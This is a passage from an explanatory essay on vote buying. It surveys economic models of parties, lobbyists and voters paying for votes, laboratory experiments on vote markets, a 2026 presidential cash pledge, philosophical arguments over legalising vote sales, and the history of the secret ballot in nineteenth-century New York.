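Y would now have to promise 5, more than winning is worth to it, so it stops. X wins and owes the second voter 2, leaving X a profit of only 0.2.

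Since Y loses anyway, it could have promised nothing, and X would have won for free. Dekel and colleagues set that outcome aside by assuming that neither party is quite sure what winning is worth to the other. Y then has a reason to keep bidding up to its limit, because it might win and its promises cost nothing if it loses.

With up-front payments, Y buys two votes at 1 each. X could match that price, and the first two voters would then sell to X because they prefer it. But Y would raise its offer to 2 per vote, at a total cost of 4, which X could not afford to match. X would be left paying 1 for the single vote that Y didn't need. X anticipates this and never bids, so Y wins although two of the three voters oppose it.

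Voters collect a total of 2 in both contests only because the bidding units are so coarse. If the parties could bid in hundredths, X would still have to promise about 2.1 in the first contest, while Y could win the second for 0.02.

### Who wins and who gets paid

In the general result for campaign promises, X's lead among the voters is the smallest sum that Y would have to promise to win a majority if X promised nothing. Y wins only if it values winning more than X does by at least that sum. The winner has to promise enough to beat the most that the loser would pay, adjusted for X's lead. The money goes to voters near the median, and only their preferences affect the result.

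When parties pay voters up front, the party that values winning more wins, provided the two parties' values differ by more than a few of the smallest units of money per vote. The winner pays at most one such unit for each vote it needs, and voters' preferences have no effect.

Suppose there are 1,001 voters, of whom 601 prefer X by $10 each and 400 prefer Y. Winning is worth $5,000 to X and $5,500 to Y. To overcome X's lead, Y must win over 101 voters at just over $10 each, or about $1,010 in total. With campaign promises, Y would therefore need to value winning at about $6,010, so X wins and promises roughly $4,490. With up-front payments, Y wins by offering a cent per vote and buying 501 votes for $5.01.

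Competition through promises works like an ordinary auction with rising bids, where the loser pays nothing and so may as well bid up to its limit. In the cash contest a losing bidder has to pay, so a party that expects to lose doesn't start. The threat of a higher bid keeps it out, and the winner never has to make that bid. If budgets rather than the value of winning limit spending, the party with the larger budget wins the cash contest, again for almost nothing.

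The near-zero price depends on the parties knowing a lot about each other. Dekel and colleagues show that the price can stay near zero when the parties are slightly uncertain about what winning is worth to their rival. But in a similar auction with a single seller, they found an equilibrium in which the seller receives a substantial sum on average and the losing bidder may pay too. They think the same could happen with many voters. Two parties that can't tell which of them is stronger might therefore both spend heavily.

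Some historical evidence fits the comparison. Anderson and Tollison, whose work on vote buying before the secret ballot Dekel and colleagues cite, argue that the decline of this practice contributed to a rise in government spending on social policies. This would be expected if parties stopped paying voters small sums and had to promise them benefits instead. The support is weak, though, because Britain was extending the vote to poorer people over the same decades, which could have raised social spending by itself.

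### How a few random voters keep the price low

The cash result assumes that voters sell to the higher bidder without considering that their own vote might decide the outcome. This is reasonable if everyone else is selling too, because a voter who refuses Y's cent doesn't change the outcome when Y can buy someone else's vote instead.

Exactly a bare majority might instead stay with X despite its lower price, each of them knowing that X would lose without her vote. To rule this out, Dekel and colleagues add some voters who choose between the parties by tossing a coin. However everyone else votes, a voter is then pivotal only if the coin-tossers split in exactly the right way. The most likely split is half and half, which has a probability of about 8% with 100 coin-tossers and 0.8% with 10,000, so no one's chance of being pivotal can be higher than that. This limit falls toward zero as the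 number of coin-tossers grows, even if they remain a tiny share of the electorate.

But the limit falls slowly as the number of coin-tossers grows. With 10,000 coin-tossers, a voter with $100 at stake could have up to 80 cents riding on her own vote, so she might turn down a bid that was only 50 cents higher. About 6,400 coin-tossers are enough to make her accept any bid that is at least a dollar higher, but it would take about 64 million to ensure that she accepts a bid one cent higher. The argument is therefore stronger support for the claim that votes will be cheap than for the claim that they will cost a cent. These figures are also a worst case for the buyer, since her chance of deciding the outcome reaches the limit only if the other voters are almost perfectly balanced.

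### When the cash winner is the right winner

Dekel and colleagues call an outcome efficient if it gives voters and parties the largest combined gain. Y's cash victory in the three-voter example is efficient because winning is worth 2 more to Y than to X, while the voters as a group would be only 0.1 better off under X.

Now suppose the third voter prefers Y by 1 instead of 5.1. The voters as a group are then 4.2 better off under X, which outweighs Y's extra 2. Y still wins the cash contest, because the voters' preferences don't affect it. X still wins the contest in promises, but this is partly luck, since the third voter's preference doesn't affect that result either.

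Up-front buying gives a roughly efficient result if each party's value for winning is proportional to the total stake of its supporters. The original example doesn't meet this condition, because Y's value is 82% of its one supporter's stake, while X's is 42% of its two supporters' combined stake. Donations could make the values proportional if each party's supporters gave in proportion to what they stood to gain. Dekel and colleagues say this can happen in some equilibria, but each donor is tempted to leave the giving to others. If a party's value mainly reflects the profit a few insiders expect to make from government, letting it pay cash for votes makes those insiders more powerful.

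Some earlier authors, including Buchanan and Tullock, argue that buying and selling votes could be efficient if every decision had to be unanimous, since a buyer would then have to compensate every voter in full.

### Paying to remove a bad mayor

The argument so far assumes that voters want different things. Neeman and Orosel (2006), in *On the efficiency of vote buying when voters have common interests*, consider voters who all want the same thing, such as an honest small-town mayor or a company manager who doesn't waste the shareholders' money. In this model, vote buying can keep the officeholder honest, often without anyone paying anything.

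Suppose an honest year in office is worth $10,000 more to a mayor than the next best job, and a dishonest year is worth $15,000 more. Every year a challenger can offer to buy the town's votes, and the mayor can make a counter-offer. Neither can offer some voters more than others. Voters sell to the higher bidder. In a tie, they re-elect the mayor only if he or she has been honest.

If next year's money counts for 90% as much as this year's, the right to hold the office honestly from next year onwards is worth $90,000. A challenger would bid up to that. An honest mayor can keep the job by matching the bid, so challenging her is pointless, because even a failed challenge costs something. A dishonest mayor would have to bid more than $90,000 for an office that is worth no more to her than to the challenger, so she loses. Since keeping the job is worth far more than the extra $5,000 from one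 dishonest year, the mayor stays honest and no one challenges her.

Neeman and Orosel compare this with an election in which nobody may buy votes and voting takes a little effort. Since no single vote matters, nobody bothers to vote, and the mayor stays in office however she behaves. Payment gives voters a reason to take part. Bids can also reveal ability when voters can't judge it, because the most capable candidates will bid the most if the job is worth more to people who are good at it.

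The comparison makes ordinary elections look worse than they are, because many people vote without being paid. Neeman and Orosel accept that, in practice, a few partisans on each side would vote, though the winner would then depend on how many partisans each side had, not on the mayor's conduct. If everyone votes and can judge the mayor's ability as well as her honesty, the town can get much the same result without vote buying.

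Vote buying can also protect a dishonest mayor. Suppose every challenger expects later challengers not to challenge the current mayor, but to insist on honesty from anyone who replaces her. The office is then worth $135,000 to her, because she can stay dishonest, but only $90,000 to a challenger. No one bids against her because she can outbid any challenger. Neeman and Orosel exclude this case by assuming that challengers treat every mayor alike and eventually forget the past. They don't extend their conclusion to general elections, where voters disagree about what the winner should do.

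### Why a first buyer may pay for all nine legislators

A rival who can respond after the first buyer has finished can also raise the price of votes. In 1996, Groseclose and Snyder modelled two buyers who approach a legislature one after the other, each making a single set of offers. The first buyer must make winning unaffordable for the second, and the cheapest way to do that may be to buy many more votes than a majority requires.

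Suppose nine legislators don't care which side wins, and the second buyer has 100 to spend. If the first buyer pays only five of them, the second buyer can get the other four for next to nothing and needs just one more, so each of the five must receive 100, for a total of 500. If the first buyer pays all nine, the second buyer has to win back five, so paying 20 each, or 180 in total, is enough to make that too expensive.

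| Legislators the first buyer pays | How many of them the rival must win back | Payment to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 100 | 500 |
| 6 | 2 | 50 | 300 |
| 7 | 3 | 33 | 233 |
| 8 | 4 | 25 | 200 |
| 9 | 5 | 20 | 180 |

In Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model, a buyer with no rival also buys more votes than it needs, to make each member less likely to be pivotal. Here the legislators ignore their chance of being pivotal, and the surplus works by giving the rival more votes to buy back.

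In a large legislature, the first buyer has to spend about twice what the rival could spend. A first buyer with 170 would therefore give up against a rival with 100. This competition earns the legislators a total of 180 but doesn't benefit the people who live under the law they pass.

The result depends on each buyer having only one turn. *Vote Buying II* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2006) lets two lobbyists keep answering each other's offers, and a lobbyist who is outbid for one legislator can spend that money on another. When legislators don't care how they vote, the lobbyist with the larger budget now wins. The losing lobbyist never makes an offer, so the winner pays little or nothing. Groseclose and Snyder's model may suit a legislature whose procedures let one side bid last, but continuous lobbying looks more like an auction with repeated bids.

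Most legislators care how they vote because their constituents are watching. Dekel and colleagues find that these preferences influence which lobbyist wins, but count for only about half as much as money when budgets are limited. This is because when a lobbyist outbids a rival for a legislator, the rival gets back the money it had offered.

In one example, lobbyist X has 100 and lobbyist Y has 80. Two of the three legislators slightly prefer voting with X, by 0.5 each, and the third strongly prefers voting with Y, by 30.5. Y first offers 55 to the first legislator and 25 to the third. X's cheapest reply is to win back the first for 55, but this frees Y's 55 to spend on the second. X has only 45 left, so it loses. X does better to buy the third legislator for 56, even though she costs more and prefers voting with Y, because that frees only 25 of Y's money. X can then match whatever Y offers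 the second legislator.

### The $5,000 pledge of 2026

On 9 September 2026, at the Republican midterm convention in Dallas, President Donald Trump promised $5,000 to every adult US citizen if Republicans kept control of both the House and the Senate in November. Reuters' *Is Trump's $5,000 'dividend' legal and how would it work?* (2026) put the cost at about $1.2 trillion. Matthews' *Donald Trump dangles $5,000 checks in last speech before midterms* (2026) reports that Trump repeated the offer the day before the election and said people would have to spend the money in the United States. Trump didn't explain how the government would enforce this.

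The pledge was a campaign promise and not an up-front payment, because a citizen who voted for the Democrats would have received the same $5,000 as one who voted Republican or stayed home. In Dekel and colleagues' model, parties aim such promises at voters near the median, whereas Trump's offer covered every adult citizen, including tens of millions whose votes $5,000 was unlikely to change. In the main version of the model, the winning party also pays out of resources it would otherwise have kept, but the public would have paid for Trump's pledge. Vice President JD Vance suggested using tariff revenue, but the government had collected only $167 billion of it so far that fiscal year, so Reuters expected the payments to widen the deficit. Taxpayers would eventually have to cover the cost, though people who pay little tax could still have received more than they paid.

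The model also assumes that the winner keeps its promises. Congress would have had to approve the payments, and Democrats could have blocked them in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to advance. Republicans might have avoided the 60-vote requirement through a special budget procedure. Trump had promised a $2,000 dividend in November 2025 and taken no further action on it, although he sent $1,776 to about 1.45 million members of the military the following month. A voter who thought there was a one in five chance of receiving the $5,000 should have valued the promise at $1,000.

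Lawyers disagreed about whether the pledge was legal. Richard Painter, chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, wrote that it violated the federal law against paying people for their votes, according to *Trump accused of violating federal vote-buying statute with $5,000 pledge* (2026). The same article quotes John Dayl, a New Mexico attorney, who called it a campaign promise, not a payment to individuals for voting a particular way. *Auctioning Democracy* (Swartz, Seavey and Barazia, 2026) argued that it could violate federal criminal law. AFP's *What to know about Trump’s US$5,000 ‘dividend’ pledge* (2026) cited a separate restriction on promising federally funded benefits.

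In Salon's *How anti‑bribery laws apply to Trump’s promise of $5,000 payments* (2026), Austin Sarat of Amherst College wrote that the offer seemed to violate the laws against paying for votes. But he also noted that bribery involves offering money to a particular person, and Trump had not made his offer to any single voter or set of voters.

Precedent gives Trump's pledge some support. In 1982 the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the election of a Kentucky official who had promised to save taxpayers money by lowering county commissioners' salaries, a promise Reuters describes as comparable. Reuters also notes that Democrats promised a third round of COVID-19 relief payments before Georgia's Senate elections in January 2021, and delivered them after winning control of Congress. Those payments also depended in practice on who won, but Trump's pledge stated the condition openly and involved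 a much larger sum. Reuters adds that a court challenge would be difficult, because voters might struggle to show that the pledge had harmed them directly.

The condition was not met. Mesa (2026) reported in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* on 4 November that Democrats had won both chambers the day before. They took seven Senate seats from Republicans, giving them at least 54, and won about 255 House seats, by an Associated Press estimate.

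Before the election, the political scientist Kenneth Greene predicted that the pledge would probably not swing the result. In *Offering cash for votes is quite common throughout history* (Kansas Press Association, 2026), he reported that vote-buying attempts in 57 elections across 10 countries had no detectable influence on average, and argued that strong party loyalties make American voters especially hard to move. His evidence concerns parties that hand out cash, food and other benefits in return for votes, so it applies only indirectly to a promise to pay everyone if one side wins.

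The Republican defeat doesn't settle the question, because the party might have lost by more without the pledge. The effect would be difficult to measure in any case, because Trump made the same offer to every adult citizen, so there is no comparison group of voters who didn't receive it.

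## An open market in which voters buy and sell votes among themselves

The buyers discussed so far have been outsiders such as developers, lobbyists and parties. Voters could also trade votes with one another, and some economists have hoped that this would correct majority rule's main weakness, which is that every vote counts the same however much the voter cares.

*Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) gives an example in which Maud, Mary and Eve must choose between options M and E. Maud prefers M by 10, Mary prefers M by 12, and Eve prefers E by 30. M wins by two votes to one, although E is worth 8 more to the group. If Eve could pay the other two 13 each for their votes, all three would be better off than under M: Maud by 3, Mary by 1 and Eve by 4.

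James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock put vote trading at the centre of their theory of majority rule in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), and the sociologist James Coleman supported them in 1966. Much of the early debate was about *logrolling*, in which a legislator gives up her vote on an issue she cares little about in exchange for another legislator's vote on one she cares about a lot.

### Three trades that leave everyone worse off

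In 1973 William Riker and Steven Brams replied with an example of three voters and six proposals. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) works through this example. The table shows what each voter gains or loses if a proposal passes.

| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| Y | 3 | −4 | 2 |
| W | 2 | −4 | 3 |
| Z | −4 | 2 | 3 |
| T | −4 | 3 | 2 |
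| V | 2 | 3 | −4 |

Without trades, every proposal passes by two votes to one and each voter ends up with 2. But voter 2 can trade her vote on X for voter 3's vote on Y. Both proposals then fail. Each trader forgoes a gain of 2 but avoids a loss of 4, while voter 1 loses 6. The other two pairs can make similar trades.

| After this trade | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
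| Voters 2 and 3 defeat X and Y | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Voters 1 and 2 defeat W and Z | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Voters 1 and 3 defeat T and V | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade leaves the two traders better off by a combined 4 and the third voter worse off by 6. This loss is a voting externality, and after three trades every voter has suffered it once. The example assumes that traders don't look ahead to later trades.

Riker and Brams chose their numbers to make the point, so the example can't show how often trades do harm. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (Jones, 2024) estimated this for an imaginary committee whose members don't know one another's views, using preferences from a survey of American voters about government regulation and government action on inequality. About 38.5% of the trades members would offer were good for the group on average, so most were harmful. The share depends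 heavily on how much people care about the issues. It was about 95% in one artificial population where trading worked unusually well, and zero in another where most voters felt strongly about both issues.

Tullock had also claimed that trading would lead a group to the package of decisions that could beat every other package in a head-to-head vote, if there was one. R. E. Park showed in 1967 that trading cannot help a group reach that package. If a package goes against the majority on one issue, that majority will prefer the same package with that one decision reversed. So only the package that sides with the majority on each issue can beat all the others, and the group gets that package by voting without trades. Park's argument assumes that a voter's view on one issue doesn't depend on how the others turn out.

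### Why votes have no ordinary price

A market in which voters trade votes for money needs a price at which buyers want exactly as many votes as sellers offer. Casella and colleagues show that no such price exists for Maud, Mary and Eve.

Suppose the price is 11. Eve buys Maud's vote and now controls two of the three. Mary's vote is now worthless, so she wants to sell it too, but Eve has no use for it. The same thing happens at any positive price at which Eve buys one vote. If the price is above 30, Eve won't buy, but the other two want to sell. If it is zero, Eve wants a vote, but nobody has a reason to sell her the deciding one.

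A vote has value only as part of a majority, so one more vote can be worth a great deal to a buyer who is one short and nothing to a buyer who already has enough. Economists knew about this problem by the 1970s, and it largely stopped theoretical work on vote trading among voters for decades.

Casella and colleagues get around this problem by relaxing the idea of a market price in two ways. Voters may choose at random between buying and selling, and supply has to equal demand only on average. When supply and demand don't match, the market picks a buyer's order at random and fills it completely or not at all.

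If everyone knows who prefers what, the price in the example is 6. Maud offers her vote for sale, Eve tries to buy one, and Mary tosses a coin to decide whether to buy or sell. Mary is content to do this because both choices are worth 3 to her on average:

- If she sells, there is an even chance that Eve buys her vote instead of Maud's, which would earn her 6.
- If she tries to buy, there is an even chance that she gets Maud's vote before Eve does. She would then pay 6 to secure an outcome worth 12.

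Eve loses only if Mary tries to buy and gets there first, so Eve wins three times out of four. The group gains 28 on average, compared with 22 under majority rule. But Eve would win just as often if her stake were 15 instead of 30. M would then be the better choice, and the group's average gain would drop to 16.75.

### Two buyers and a crowd of sellers

*Democracy Undone* (Casella and Turban, 2014) extends this kind of market to any odd number of voters who know whether they belong to the majority or the minority. Suppose nine people vote on a proposal. One opposes it and would lose $100 if it passed. The other eight support it; one of them would gain $80 and the other seven would gain $50 each.

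The seven supporters with $50 at stake all offer to sell. If one refused, a buyer could still get four votes from the other six, and once someone holds five votes, the rest are worthless. So a supporter can't protect the $50 by refusing, but might earn some money by selling.

The $80 supporter's side has eight of the nine votes, but her allies are selling theirs, so she can protect the proposal only by buying votes herself. To be sure of winning, she and the dissenter each need five votes, which means buying four in addition to their own. In general, each buyer seeks (*n* − 1)/2 additional votes, where *n* is the number of voters. Only seven votes are for sale, so only one of them can get four.

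The price of a vote is

**2/(n + 1) × the lower of the two buyers' stakes**

With nine voters and a lower stake of $80, a vote costs $16 and the four votes cost $64. The dissenter always tries to buy. The $80 supporter tries to buy with probability (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), or 80%, and otherwise offers to sell her vote. Either choice is worth $8 to her on average, because offering to sell gives her an even chance of receiving $16, and trying to buy gives her an even chance of paying $64 for an outcome worth $80.

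The dissenter wins whenever the $80 supporter sells, which happens 20% of the time, and wins half the time when they both try to buy, so her total chance of winning is 60%. The proposal is worth $430 to its supporters and costs her $100. Under the market, the nine voters together get an average of $232 in value, whereas they would have gotten $430 under majority rule.

If the dissenter's stake were less than half the rival buyer's, she would be the one who sometimes sells, and her chance would drop to 40%. When her stake is only slightly below her rival's, both buyers randomise and the price lies between the two values the formula gives for their stakes.

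These calculations don't depend on the size of the majority. With four dissenters and five supporters, an outside buyer could defeat the proposal by paying one supporter to switch. In this market, the keenest dissenter still needs to buy four votes, because her three allies are selling theirs too. The keenest supporter may spend $64 buying votes from people who agree with her, to secure a result they would all have had for free without any trading.

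In a large electorate, one vote costs very little, but a majority is expensive. With 1,001 voters and $100 as the lower of the two top stakes, a vote costs about 20 cents, and the 500 extra votes needed for a majority cost about $99.80. In the cash contest between two parties, a majority cost almost nothing because the weaker party stayed out. In the vote market, the weaker buyer has little reason to stay out because an order that can't be filled costs nothing.

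Casella and Turban also try a rule for filling orders under which a buyer must accept part of an order, so the loser may have to pay for votes that are no use to her. In small groups, an equilibrium with two buyers and many sellers can still exist under this rule, at a lower price. But the chance that it exists falls toward zero as the electorate grows, so the results below for large electorates depend on filling orders completely or not at all.

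### How often the minority wins

To find out how often the minority wins, Casella and Turban draw each voter's stake at random from the same range, with all values equally likely. The last column of the table gives their upper limit on how often the minority's total stake could exceed the majority's. This limit holds for any distribution of stakes, as long as each voter's stake is drawn independently from it.

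| Voters | In the minority | Minority wins at least | Minority should win at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 33% | 11% |
| 21 | 1 | almost 29% | 5% |
| 19 | 2 | over 40% | 0.7% |
| 27 | 3 | almost 45% | 0.05% |
| Very many | any fixed share | 50% | almost never |

When all stakes are equally likely, the chance that a lone dissenter among nine voters has a larger stake than the other eight combined is 1 in 362,880, far below 11%.

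The equilibrium exists only if the less keen of the two buyers has a high enough stake. The minimum required is at most about half of the second-highest stake on the other side. When the condition fails, Casella and Turban assume that nobody trades and the majority wins, which is why the percentages in the third column are minimums. The condition rarely fails in larger groups. If a third of the voters are in the minority, it holds 98.3% of the time with nine voters and more than 99.9% of the time with 21. An equilibrium in which nobody trades also always exists, because offering to trade is pointless if no one else does.

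In a very large electorate, both buyers almost always try to buy votes and each has an even chance of success, so the market works like a coin toss whether the minority is 10% or 40% of the voters. If the minority is a third of the voters, majority rule secures two thirds of the total value at stake on average, while the coin toss secures half, which is 25% less. If the minority is 15%, the coin toss secures more than 40% less than majority rule.

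These losses depend on the two sides caring equally on average. With a minority of one third, a coin toss would do better than majority rule only if the minority cared more than twice as much per person as the majority. Small groups can also gain from trade when one person cares far more than the rest, as Eve did.

Everyone in this model can borrow freely, so nobody is short of money. The bias toward the minority comes from voters who sell without considering the harm to their allies, and it would exist even if everyone were equally wealthy. Unequal wealth would add another problem, because a rich voter might pay $10,000 for a result when a poor voter who cares just as much can pay only $100. The two buyers would then often be the richest person on each side rather than the one who cared most, and a side with no rich members might have no serious buyer.

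### Testing the market in a laboratory

Real vote sales are usually illegal and secret, so Casella and colleagues tested their theory on students at the California Institute of Technology in June 2009. They ran four sessions with groups of five and four with groups of nine.

At the start of each round, the computer randomly assigned every student to one of two sides and gave her a stake of up to 1,000 points, which she would earn if her side won. Students knew only their own side and stake. They had two minutes to post and accept offers for votes on a shared screen, and then they voted. Each group played 20 rounds, five with each of four sets of stakes. With a loan of 10,000 points, hardly anyone ran short of cash.

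Because the students didn't know who was on which side, the predicted price was lower than in Casella and Turban's model. A student who sold her vote still had an even chance of agreeing with whoever bought the majority, so controlling the result herself was worth less. The predicted price was the second-highest stake divided by (*n* + 1) if students didn't mind risk, and up to twice that if they disliked it.

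| Group size | Two highest stakes | Other stakes | Predicted price | Price students were approaching | Rounds in which one of the two keenest held a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 957 and 903 | high | 151–302 | 242 | 40% |
| 5 | 957 and 903 | low | 151–302 | 233 | 50% |
| 5 | 753 and 501 | high | 84–168 | 162 | 60% |
| 5 | 753 and 501 | low | 84–168 | 117 | 100% |
| 9 | 957 and 903 | high | 90–180 | 200 | 0% |
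| 9 | 957 and 903 | low | 90–180 | 196 | 25% |
| 9 | 753 and 501 | high | 50–100 | 143 | 0% |
| 9 | 753 and 501 | low | 50–100 | 136 | 15% |

Prices started above the predicted range and fell with experience. They approached the range in groups of five but stayed above it in groups of nine, although the difference was within the margin of error for the two sets with higher top stakes. Casella and colleagues suspect that two minutes was too short for nine people to find the right price.

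The theory predicts that one voter will almost always buy a majority of the votes. In the experiment, this happened in 62.5% of rounds with five students but only 10% of rounds with nine. The rates rose to 80% and 20% in the last five rounds of each session, when students had the most practice. The experiment is reasonable evidence for the theory in very small groups, weak evidence in groups of nine, and no evidence about a city or a country.

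The theory better predicted when a market would be harmful. Whenever most students had high stakes, the group earned significantly less than it would have under majority rule. When only a few had high stakes, it earned about as much or slightly more, and the gain was statistically significant in just one of four cases. Groups of nine often earned more than the theory predicted, mainly because the students concentrated the votes less than predicted.

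In these sessions nobody knew which side had the majority. Casella, Palfrey and Turban (2012), in *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders*, ran further sessions in which everyone knew, and compared an open market with one in which only the two sides' leaders could trade. In every session with unequal sides, the minority won too often in the open market and too rarely when the leaders traded. A leader takes account of all her members' stakes, so she won't sell the result for less than it is worth to them. But each leader also has a reason to hide how much her side cares, so some deals that would benefit both sides fall through. In theory, trading through leaders still improves on majority rule because the leaders make only deals that benefit both sides.

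Casella and Macé review the literature and conclude that vote trading and vote markets are typically inefficient. They find better results when each voter has a fixed supply of votes to spread over several decisions, and so shifts votes between decisions instead of trading with other voters.

### Should it be legal to sell a vote?

In 1998 the philosopher Michael Sandel could write that no one defended the outright sale of votes. Several philosophers now do. Christopher Freiman gives four reasons for legalising it in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Vote Markets*, a blog post about his longer article of the same name:

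- The buyer and the seller both expect to benefit.
- The state already lets citizens vote for unjust or harmful candidates, so it should also let them sell their votes if they wish.
- A market would let a minority with strong preferences prevail over a majority that hardly cares.
- Candidates may already promise voters $1,000 in subsidies, which is much like giving them $1,000 in cash.

The third reason is the old argument from intensity, which Casella and Turban's results weaken. Freiman imagines that 51% of voters barely prefer one candidate while 49% strongly prefer the other. If nobody in the majority cares much, Casella and Turban's equilibrium doesn't exist, and the minority may well win as Freiman expects. But a majority of millions will usually include a few people who care a great deal. The keenest voters on each side then have equal chances of deciding the outcome, so the minority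 has an even chance of winning whether it is passionate or apathetic.

The fourth reason does not account for how much cheaper it can be to buy a vote with an up-front payment than with a campaign promise. The law professor Pamela Karlan notes two other differences, according to the columnist Jeff Jacoby. Promised benefits arrive only if the public elects the candidate, and a candidate who has already paid for a vote may feel no further duty to represent the seller.

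Freiman's first reason doesn't account for people other than the buyer and seller. Jacoby describes a Harvard class in which Sandel asked the economist Greg Mankiw whether his support for voluntary exchange extended to selling votes. Mankiw said no, because a sale affects third parties. Jacoby objects that the same is true when someone wins a vote by persuasion, flattery or lies, all of which are legal. This shows that harm to others can't be the only reason for a ban. Still, money makes the harm easier to cause, because a buyer doesn't have to convince anyone that the outcome is good.

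#### Would the rich buy the votes of the poor?

Debra Satz, another critic, argues that poor people would be much more likely than rich people to sell, which would give the rich disproportionate power. Freiman replies that money already distorts politics through donations and advertising, and that the state could limit spending on votes as it limits campaign spending. *Effective Vote Markets and the Tyranny of Wealth* (Archer, Engelen and Ivanković, 2017) recounts an earlier response to Freiman, which is that even if the state gave every citizen the same sum to spend on votes, the poor would still have a stronger reason to sell.

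James Stacey Taylor, who is often grouped with the defenders, makes a narrower claim. He doubts most of the supposed benefits of vote markets and thinks that their supporters should have to prove their case. But he argues that Satz's objection applies only to unrestricted markets, and he describes one that he thinks would avoid it. Imagine a society of 30 poor, 60 middle-class and 10 rich people:

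| Class | Typical wealth | Price of a vote | Votes in each package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | $10,000 | $1 | 3 |
| Middle | $500,000 | $50 | 6 |
| Rich | $100 million | $10,000 | 1 |

Vote prices are proportional to the seller's wealth, so nobody has a stronger reason to sell than anyone else. Buyers must take votes in packages that match the make-up of society, so they can't buy only the cheap votes of the poor. At least two buyers with equal budgets must compete, which forces them to win sellers over with policies as well as money.

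Archer and colleagues point out that a package costs $10,303, more than everything a typical poor person owns. All 100 votes would cost $103,030, about 0.1% of a rich person's wealth. The scheme pays rich sellers 10,000 times as much as poor ones. Equal budgets don't help if two parties backed by the rich can afford to enter the market and the party of the poor can't.

Further rules, such as a low limit on donations or party budgets, could fix this, but each removes some of what made the market attractive. Fixed prices reveal little about how much people care, and low budgets leave many willing sellers without a buyer. If equal budgets lead voters to sell to the party they already prefer, parties pay for votes they would have received for free. Archer and colleagues conclude that a vote market can avoid domination by the rich or deliver its promised benefits, but not both. They establish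 this in detail only for Taylor's scheme and the repairs they consider, so a cleverer design might still do both.

#### What is a vote for?

Sandel and Satz also raise an objection that doesn't depend on who is rich. They argue that citizens hold votes in order to serve the common good, and that treating a vote as private property corrupts it. Freiman answers that a state that took this seriously would also have to bar ignorant citizens from voting, since they are unlikely to serve the common good either. His reply works against a rule that voters must choose well, but it is weaker against a ban on taking money for votes, which the state can apply to everyone without judging anyone's competence.

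Jason Brennan accepts part of the objection. He and Peter Jaworski argue that selling a vote is not wrong in principle, and he defends buying votes if the buyer uses them to promote the common good. This moral position answers Sandel and Satz directly, because a paid vote for a good policy can serve the public better than an unpaid vote for a bad one. But it would be hard to turn into law, because courts would have to decide which policies were good.

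In *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2022) offers an objection that would apply even among people with equal wealth. Three campers in the wilderness have the materials to make either fishing rods or bows and arrows, and agree to decide by majority vote. Two of them, Seller and Upright, prefer rods. The third, Buyer, prefers bows and pays Seller a small sum to vote for them, so bows win.

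Lippert-Rasmussen argues that Upright has no duty to accept this result. The three had agreed to settle their disagreement about which tools to make by giving equal weight to each person's opinion on that question. Seller still thinks rods are better, and his vote expresses only his preference for bows plus cash over rods without cash. Lippert-Rasmussen allows that stronger reasons could sometimes outweigh this objection, and he doesn't claim that every individual sale is wrong, since a poor person may sell a vote to buy food.

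In Casella and Turban's market, most votes would be like Seller's. If the lone dissenter among nine voters bought four votes, the official count would be 5 to 4 against a proposal that eight of the nine wanted.

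## New York after the secret ballot: paying opponents to stay home

A buyer in Casella and Turban's market takes over the vote and casts it. In a general election, the seller still fills in the ballot after the buyer has paid, so the buyer needs a way to check how the seller voted. For most of the nineteenth century, American elections made this easy.

Lepore's *How we used to vote* describes how a voter in 1859 brought his own ballot, because officials did not supply them. It was a printed "party ticket" that he had cut out of a newspaper or taken from a party worker at the polls. He carried it through the crowd to a platform against the wall of a building and passed it through a window to an election judge. In some towns, voters used no paper and called out the names of their candidates.

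A ticket listed one party's candidates for every office. A voter who wanted to mix parties had to tear up two tickets and paste the pieces together (political scientist Scott Guenther, in *Voting Alone*). A party worker who put a ticket in a wavering voter's hand and walked him to the polls could therefore be nearly sure of his vote, and at worst the man would not vote.

Many reformers of the time worried more about stuffed ballot boxes than about bribery, so they tried to make voting even more visible. DeBats writes in *Vote Buying in Nineteenth Century US Elections* that Samuel Jollie, a New York music dealer, designed a glass ballot box so that bystanders could see every ticket go in. New York City bought 1,200 of them for the elections of 1857. The glass kept anyone from hiding ballots in a false bottom, but vote buyers could still watch how the men they had paid voted. DeBats thinks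 publicity may also have discouraged bribery, at least where men voted aloud, because their neighbours were watching too.

### What the booth hid

The secret ballot, which Americans called the Australian ballot after its place of origin, replaced the party tickets with an official ballot that each voter marked in private. Massachusetts was the first state to adopt it statewide, in 1888, and thirty-six states had it within a decade, according to *Ballot reform, the personal vote, and political representation*. New York changed its law in 1890.

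An opponent who wants $10 to switch her vote will accept even one cent if nobody can see her ballot, because she can take the money and still vote as she always meant to. The buyer gets nothing for the money. *Secret Ballot Protects Incumbency Advantage* makes the same point about the American parties, which would not risk money on a deal they could no longer enforce.

The voting booth hid how people voted, but anyone standing outside the polling place could still see who went in. This affects the three kinds of payment differently.

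| Payment | What the buyer has to check | Can the buyer check it under a secret ballot? |
|---|---|---|
| Switching payment | How she voted | No |
| Abstention payment | That she stayed away | Yes |
| Turnout payment | That she came | Yes, but the buyer must trust that she is a supporter |

Official lists of who voted make it even easier to prove that someone stayed home, and the legal scheme in a later section relies on them. Paying people to switch their vote can still work under a secret ballot, because some sellers keep their word even when no one can check. Present-day field experiments examine this question.

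### What the New York newspapers reported

In *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, Cox and Kousser (1981) looked for this change in New York State to try to settle a dispute about why turnout in the northern United States fell so far around 1900. Before then, turnout in presidential elections often exceeded 80% of eligible voters.

The political scientist Walter Dean Burnham took the high turnout figures at face value. He argued that strong parties and real issues had drawn an engaged public to the polls, and that this public withdrew as industrial and financial interests came to dominate politics. Philip Converse and Jerrold Rusk attributed the decline to new election rules. Converse added that many of the earlier votes were corrupt, so turnout fell partly because the secret ballot ended widespread rural corruption.

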